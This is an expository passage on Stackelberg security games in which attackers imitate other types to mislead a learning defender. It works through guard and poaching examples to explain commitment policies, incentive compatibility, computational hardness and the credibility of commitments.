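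While she waits, she must keep using a defence she may already know is poor. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the resulting loss by having her test a new coverage for one round, then return to her best guess so far for many rounds before acting on the result. Her total extra loss, compared with a defender who knew the attacker's payoffs from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. She has to fix this policy before play begins. If she doesn't know γ, she can run several searches side by side, each with twice the delay of the one before, though this weakens the guarantee somewhat.

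Which side leads can depend on how quickly each side reacts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) considers a decision-maker, such as a lender, whose applicants gradually adapt to its rules. If the lender changes its rules rarely, applicants have time to adjust to each version, and the lender is in effect the leader. If it changes them faster than applicants can adjust, the applicants lead. A defender who reconsiders her coverage after every attack may therefore give up the leader's role, even though she announces each coverage first.

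Delay helps little against a very patient attacker, because the delay needed grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Albert and colleagues note that the guarantee requires the follower to be less patient than the leader. In Chen and colleagues' model, a follower tries out false identities. They describe this as roughly the opposite case, because the follower is willing to wait and the leader isn't.

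A limit on how much the attacker can distort his behaviour also protects the defender. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader who estimates a follower's type from imprecise observations of his actions. The follower has a manipulation budget, which limits his squared departures from the action that is best for him in each round, summed over all rounds. The leader's average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero if the budget stays fixed as the game gets longer, but it need not shrink at all if the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's best learning rule doesn't require her to know the budget.

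If the leader uses a poor learning rule, a little manipulation by the follower can help her. In one example, the rule leads her to estimate the follower's type at about 46 percent of its true value, while he wants her to overestimate it. Slight manipulation raises her estimate to about 48 percent and reduces her average loss by roughly 0.3 percent. With a larger manipulation budget, he distorts his actions so much that she ends up worse off than if he had been honest. He doesn't manipulate in the final round, because she has no later estimate for him to influence.

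## What can a defender do when the attacker can shape what she learns?

When an attacker deceives a defender, he acts before she has decided how to respond. She can reverse this order by committing to a policy before any evidence arrives and letting him know what it is. The policy fixes which defence she will use for each thing she might learn. The attacker then knows how she will respond to any pretence, so she can choose responses that leave him worse off if he pretends.

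### Fixing the response in advance

When the strong attacker could smuggle his safe-breaking equipment past the defender at a cost of 3/8 and *q* was 0.8, she lost 0.35 on average, no less than if she had never looked for the equipment.

Now suppose she announces beforehand that she will cover A with probability 3/4 if she sees equipment and 5/8 if she doesn't. A strong attacker gains 3/4 if he brings it openly. If he hides it, he gains 3 × 3/8 from A minus 3/8 for the smuggling, which is again 3/4. She can raise the 5/8 very slightly to break the tie, so he brings it openly and she loses 1/4. If she sees no equipment, the attacker is weak, and he goes to B and she loses 5/8. Her average loss is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.325.

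To get this, she has to overprotect A against weak attackers. If the street is empty, she now knows that the attacker is weak, and she would lose only 1/2 with the half-and-half defence. She accepts losing an extra 1/8 to each weak attacker so that the strong ones reveal themselves.

If *q* is 0.4, the defender does better to be lenient with strong attackers. Without a policy, they all hid their equipment and netted 9/8, and she lost 0.5. She can instead promise to cover A with probability only 5/8 when she sees equipment, and to cover the targets equally when she doesn't. A strong attacker then nets 9/8 whether or not he hides his equipment, so he doesn't hide it, and her expected loss falls to 0.45. He does as well as before because he saves the cost of smuggling.

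Both policies are incentive compatible, which means that no type gains by imitating another. For every pair of types θ and θ′,

what θ gets by behaving as θ ≥ what θ gets by behaving as θ′

In the poaching paper, Gan and colleagues prove that a defender can always find an incentive-compatible policy at least as good as her best fixed defence. She can assign that fixed defence to every attacker type, so no attacker gains by pretending to be another type.

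### The ranger and the poacher

The policies above use evidence that costs something to fake. When the defender learns from the attacker's choice of targets, she has another way to discourage imitation, which is to change what the imitator has to do to stay in character. The poaching example shows how. A ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher goes to one of them, with these payoffs:

| Ranger patrols | Poacher goes to | Ranger | Type A poacher | Type B poacher |
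|---|---|---|---|---|
| area 1 | area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| area 1 | area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| area 2 | area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| area 2 | area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Let *x* be the probability that the ranger patrols area 1. Area 1 is then worth 3 − 4*x* to a type A poacher, and area 2 is worth (4/3)*x* − 1. Both are worth 0 at *x* = 3/4. He breaks the tie in the ranger's favour by going to area 1, which gives her 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. A type B poacher finds the two areas equally good at *x* = 1/2. He also goes to area 1 when tied, and the ranger gets 0.

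As before, if the ranger trusts what she learns, a type A poacher raises his payoff from 0 to 1 by imitating type B, and she gets 0 from both types.

The best policy keeps the same two patrol plans and changes only where a type B poacher goes. When the ranger thinks she faces type B, she patrols area 1 slightly more than half the time, so that he prefers area 2. This lowers her payoff only slightly, from 0 to (−1 + 0.99)/2 = −0.005. But a type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must now also go to area 2, where he gets (1/3 − 1)/2 = −1/3. He does better by not pretending, which gives him 0. A type B poacher has no reason to imitate type A, since that would give him −1/2.

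The two types are equally likely, so the ranger's expected payoff is

½ × ½ + ½ × (−0.005) = 1/4 − 1/400 = 0.2475

The defender's best single patrol plan still gives her a payoff of 0. She gains a great deal here by having a tie broken slightly against her, although in the standard model she wants ties broken in her favour.

In the guard game the defender gives up even less by using the same trick, because she minds losing A and B equally. She covers A with probability 3/4 if the attacker behaves as a strong one would. If he behaves as a weak one would, she covers A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. A weak attacker then prefers B, so a strong attacker pretending to be weak must also attack B, where he gains 0.51 instead of the 3/4 he would gain without pretending. The defender loses about 1/4 to strong attackers and 1/2 to weak ones, which is the least she could lose even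 if she always knew the attacker's type.

This result depends on the attacker continuing to act like the type he imitates. Suppose instead that he can stop pretending once her coverage is final. If she covers A with probability *a* against attackers who appear weak, a strong attacker can pose as weak, attack A and gain 3(1 − *a*). To give him no reason to pose, she has to let him gain at least that much anyway, so she loses at least 1 − *a* to him, just as if she had used the same coverage against everybody. In this version of the guard game, no policy does better than her best fixed defence. But if she keeps watching, he can surprise her only once.

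The attacker also has to know the policy for it to work. A strong attacker who hasn't heard of it may pose as weak, hoping to face the half-and-half defence. He would then end up attacking B, and the defender would lose 0.51 instead of 1/4. Gan and colleagues assume that the defender announces her policy or that attackers learn it from experience.

### What it can cost to ignore deception

In the guard game, a defender who trusts what she learns loses at most an extra 1/4. In other games a leader can lose nearly everything. The payoffs below explain how a trusting leader ended up with almost nothing in the poaching paper's example. Each cell gives the payoffs of the leader, a type A follower and a type B follower, in that order, and ε is a tiny positive number:

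| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0.8, 1 | ε, 1, 0.8 |

A type A follower plays right whatever the leader does, and a type B follower plays left. If the leader knows the follower's type, her best choice is bottom against type A, which gives her ε, and top against type B, which gives her 1. But an honest type B follower gets only 0.2. If he pretends to be type A, the leader plays bottom, he plays right to keep up the pretence, and he gets 0.8. A leader who trusts what she sees therefore believes every follower is type A and always gets ε.

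If the types are equally likely, the defender would average 1/2 by always playing top. She loses that 1/2 by trying to collect ε from type A, because what she does to collect it is what type B wants. The ratio of 1/2 to ε grows without limit as ε shrinks.

The defender can safely get a small part of the gain. If she commits to playing bottom against type A one time in four, type B gets 0.8/4 = 0.2 by pretending to be type A, which is no more than he gets by being honest. Her average payoff is then 1/2 + ε/8.

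### Building a policy for many types

The defender can find a good policy by hand when there are two attacker types, but with a hundred she needs a method, and first a way to compare policies. If she doesn't know how likely each type is, she might judge each policy by its worst possible result. Gan and colleagues show in the paper on the guard game that this doesn't work when one possible type has interests exactly opposed to hers. No policy gets her more than her maximin payoff against that type. She already gets that much in the worst case if she believes everything she learns, so no other policy would look better than believing everything.

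They use a relative measure instead. They first shift the defender's payoffs so that none is negative. Then, for each type of attacker, they divide her payoff under the policy by what she would get if he were honest. The policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. In the guard game we can add 1 to each payoff, so that she gets 1 if the attack fails and 0 if it succeeds. She then gets 3/4 against an honest strong attacker and 1/2 against an honest weak one. If she trusts what she learns, she gets only 1/2 against strong attackers, so the efficiency is 2/3. The policy that steers supposed weak attackers to B has an efficiency of 1, apart from the tiny adjustment that breaks the tie.

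The measure has drawbacks. It ignores probabilities, so it ranks trusting the evidence above the fixed 3/4 defence (efficiency 1/2) even when four attackers in five are strong and the fixed defence loses less on average. It also depends on how much we add to her payoffs. If we added 10 instead of 1, trusting the evidence would have an efficiency of 0.97.

To find the best policy, their algorithm picks a target efficiency *e*, tries to build a policy that reaches it, and then tries a higher or lower *e*. It builds the policy one type at a time:

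1. Work out the defender's best commitment against each type if he were honest, and sort the types from the most to the least profitable for her.
2. For the next type in the list, find the lowest acceptable coverage of each target. It must give her at least *e* times her honest payoff if he attacks there, and it must leave the target unattractive to every type already dealt with, so that none of them would pose as this one to attack it.
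3. Steer this type to the target he likes best under those minimum coverages. Elsewhere, use the minimum or the coverage from step 1, whichever is lower, so that she never needs more guards than she has.

In the guard game, take *e* = 1. For the strong type, the minimum coverage is 3/4 at either target. He prefers A, so the defender uses the usual 3/4 at A and 1/4 at B. For the weak type, she needs coverage of at least 1/2 at either target to get her honest payoff. She must also keep a strong attacker from gaining more than 3/4 by posing as weak, which requires coverage of at least 3/4 at A but only 1/4 at B. The minimums are therefore 3/4 at A and 1/2 at B. Given these minimums, the weak attacker prefers B, so she steers him there with the half-and-half defence, which is the policy we found by hand.

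The order matters because an attacker who imitates a type earlier in the list does the defender little harm. She earns at least *e* times what she would have earned from the more profitable type. So the algorithm has to prevent imitation in only one direction at each step, and the finished policy is incentive compatible in both directions. The algorithm's running time grows only moderately with the number of targets, guards and types.

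If the defender can't list the possible types, Gan and colleagues suggest a heuristic based on a model of imperfectly rational players. She makes the commitment that is best against the type she seems to face. When that type would be indifferent between several targets, she steers him to one chosen at random, rather than always to the one that suits her best. The probability of choosing target *i* is proportional to exp(φ*uᵢ*), where *uᵢ* is her payoff from an attack there and φ is a number she sets. The choice usually matters to an impostor, though not to an attacker who really is of that type.

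In the guard game the heuristic isn't enough. A supposed weak attacker goes to A or B with equal probability, so a strong one who poses as weak averages (3/2 + 1/2)/2 = 1. This is less than the 3/2 he would get from a trusting defender but more than the 3/4 he gets by being honest, so he still lies, and the defender loses 1/2 as before.

### When the calculation is hard

The algorithm relies on a property of security games: more protection at a target always helps the defender and hurts every attacker type that attacks there. She can therefore work out a minimum coverage for each target separately. Other Stackelberg games lack this property, and Gan and colleagues prove that for them even deciding whether a policy can reach a given efficiency is NP-complete.

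The poaching paper has a stronger result for a leader who knows the probabilities of the types and wants the highest average payoff. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists assume, then with *k* types no fast algorithm can guarantee her much more than 1/*k* of the best possible payoff. This is true even if the follower has only three actions, and whether or not the leader insists on incentive compatibility. She can achieve 1/*k* with a crude method, in which she finds the policy with the highest payoff against each type alone and uses the best of these policies.

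In the proof, each point in a network stands for a type of follower. The leader can profit from two types at once only if no line joins them. To find her best policy, she would therefore have to find the largest set of points with no lines between them, which is known to be a hard problem. If followers always told the truth, she could solve for each type separately. The problem is also manageable when there are only a few types.

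Randomising the policy itself helps in two ways. First, it can raise the leader's payoff, as another patrol example shows. The ranger gets 1 if she catches the poacher and −1 if she misses him. The poacher is equally likely to be any of three types. One is a generalist, who values both areas equally and whose interests are exactly opposed to the ranger's. The other two are specialists, one who can gain only in area 1 and one who can gain only in area 2.

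A ranger who recognises a specialist can patrol his area every day and get 1. If she thinks she faces the generalist, her policy has to steer him to one area or the other. Suppose it is area 1, which she then patrols at most half the time. The area 1 specialist gains at least 1/2 by posing as the generalist, so he does, and she gets nothing from him. If she steers the generalist to area 2 instead, the area 2 specialist can do the same. Either way, her average payoff is at most 1/3.

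If the ranger tosses a coin to decide where to steer a supposed generalist, an impostor has to go to the area that is useless to him half the time. Pretending would leave him worse off on average, so both specialists are honest and the ranger averages 2/3. The patrol plans were already random, but under each one the poacher knew where he was supposed to go, and the coin makes that uncertain too.

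Randomising also makes the calculation easier. Gan and colleagues prove that the best randomised policy that keeps every type honest is the solution of a single linear program, which computers solve quickly. If the leader allows some types to lie, the problem is as hard as before.

### How much policies help in random games

In the random security games described earlier, a policy helped substantially only when the attacker could pose as someone whose interests exactly opposed the defender's. In those games, the best policy sometimes recovered nearly everything she would have earned from honest attackers. The random heuristic usually did better than trusting the evidence but worse than the best policy.

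The poaching paper tests a wider class of random games, which vary in how strongly the two sides' interests conflict. A leader who trusted a lying follower usually did almost as well as if he had been honest, probably because some lies helped her and offset the ones that hurt. The gap was largest when the conflict was moderate, grew with the number of follower types, and shrank as the players had more actions. When Gan and colleagues mixed follower types with different degrees of conflict, trusting the follower became clearly worse than using the best policy.

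The fixed strategy based on prior probabilities did worse than any of the policies in these games, and apparently worse than trusting the follower. In the guard game at *q* = 0.8, the ranking is reversed. A leader who doesn't learn from the follower can't be fooled, but if different types call for very different treatment, she may lose more by not learning than she would by being deceived.

These policies steer the follower by making him nearly indifferent between actions, so a small error in estimating his payoffs could change his choice. Gan and colleagues tested policies that required each type to prefer the intended action by a clear margin, with payoffs between −1 and 1. A margin of 0.001 made no visible difference to the leader's payoff, 0.01 reduced it by 2 or 3 percent, and 0.1 usually reduced it by more than a third. A ranger who can't estimate a poacher's payoffs to within a few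 percent should expect to lose some of the policy's benefit.

### Other ways to protect herself

A policy asks a lot of the defender. She needs a list of types with their payoffs, a way to make her rule known and the discipline to follow it. The other remedies ask for less of this, or for different things. These are her average losses per attack in the guard game:

| Approach | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.4 |
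|---|---|---|
| trust what she learns from attacks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| maximin defence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| best fixed defence for her prior | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| policy based on equipment that costs 3/8 to hide | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| policy based on attacks, if he stays in character | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A maximin defence needs no information about the attacker, so he can't weaken it by feeding the defender false information. Against a strong attacker, it doubles her loss. But if he can imitate anybody, she would end up with the same defence by trusting what his attacks show, so she can choose it at once and skip the tests.

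**A fixed defence based on her prior** is designed for an average attacker, so the defender loses whatever she could have gained by tailoring it to the one she meets. It also relies on the attacker not having influenced the prior. If she believes that *q* is 0.8 and every attacker turns out to be weak, she loses 3/4 each time, more than she would have lost to any deception in the guard game.

**Evidence that is costly to fake** is worth more to a defender who has committed to a policy. Suppose that hiding the equipment costs the strong attacker *k*, with *q* at 0.8. Without a policy the defender loses 0.35 for any *k* below 3/4, so evidence that is somewhat costly to fake is worth nothing to her. With the best policy she loses

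0.35 − *k*/15

until *k* reaches 3/4, where hiding never pays and she loses 0.30. Every increase in the cost of faking now helps her, so it makes sense to look for signs that are awkward to hide even if they are not impossible to hide.

Güçlü and colleagues model a defender who moves first and an attacker who follows with a manipulation budget. They find that no learning rule can keep the defender's total extra loss from growing at least in proportion to that budget, up to the length of the game. If a rule accurately distinguishes two similar types of attacker, one type can gain by copying the other, because the defender will reliably believe the copy. Averaging the observations, after correcting for how the defender's own estimates affect the attacker, does as well as any other rule up to a constant factor. So once the defender has a reasonable rule, she gains more by shrinking the attacker's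 budget than by refining her statistics.

**A delayed response** works only against an impatient attacker, and the defender must keep using poor defences while she waits. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and she wants to be sure that he will never give up more than 0.01 to mislead her. By the bound given earlier, she has to wait 66 rounds if he values each round at 0.9 times the one before, and 917 rounds if he values it at 0.99 times.

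Haghtalab and colleagues also reduce the number of trials the defender needs, using a search method made for security games. The defender tries a coverage, sees which target the attacker chooses, and concludes that her best defence protects that target at least about as much as the trial did. She raises the minimum coverage for that target and tries again. The number of trials is roughly proportional to the number of targets, whereas with the best earlier method it grew with the cube of the number of targets. The method tolerates small lies because a slightly dishonest attacker can mislead her only when her coverage is close to the point where his true choice would change.

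### Will she stick to the policy?

A policy is a commitment, and the defender may want to abandon it once it has worked. If every attacker behaves honestly, her evidence is reliable, and she can often do better by using it in a way she promised not to. Attackers who foresee this will ignore the policy and go back to pretending.

The strength of the temptation varies a lot. In the poaching example, a ranger who has learned that she faces a type B poacher can gain 0.005 by shifting the patrols slightly so that he goes to area 1 instead of area 2. But type A poachers would then profit again from imitating type B, and her average payoff would fall from 0.2475 to 0.

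The temptation is greater with the hidden equipment. At *q* = 0.8, a defender who sees no equipment knows that the attacker is weak, and she could reduce her loss from 5/8 to 1/2 by covering the targets equally. At *q* = 0.4, the temptation arises when she sees equipment. She has promised the strong attacker a coverage of only 5/8 at A, and raising it to 3/4 would reduce her loss by 1/8. The planner in the ratchet effect faced the same temptation.

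A defender who will meet many attackers may keep to the policy to protect her reputation. Suppose that nobody believes her again after one breach. The ranger would then gain 0.005 once and lose 0.2475 in every later season, so she keeps to the policy as long as she values each season at about 2 percent or more of the one before. The defender who looks for equipment gains 1/8 from a breach at *q* = 0.8 and afterwards loses only 0.025 per attack, the difference between 0.35 and 0.325. She keeps to the policy only if she values each encounter at 5/6 or more of the one before.

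This works only if later attackers find out that she broke her policy. To do so, they have to know both her coverage and the evidence she had at the time, because a coverage of 1/2 at A breaks the policy after one observation but not after another. Poachers who talk to each other might work this out over several seasons, but a burglar who comes once probably couldn't.

If reputation is too weak to hold the defender to her commitment, she can arrange to be unable to break it. Haghtalab and colleagues describe their delay as the work of a third party that passes the attacker's actions on to the defender only after a set number of rounds. Until then, she doesn't have the information and so can't act on it. For the equipment policy, she could have a contractor inspect arrivals and draw up the rota by the agreed rule without telling her what he saw. She would then have to trust the contractor,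 and an attacker could try to bribe or fool him instead.

The defender may also have good reason to want to override her policy, since it covers only the types of attacker she thought of, and she might one day see signs of one who fits none of them. But if she keeps the right to override it, that right becomes part of the policy, and attackers will look for what they would have to show her to trigger it. She therefore has to set the conditions for an override in advance too, and make them as hard to fake as the rest of her evidence.
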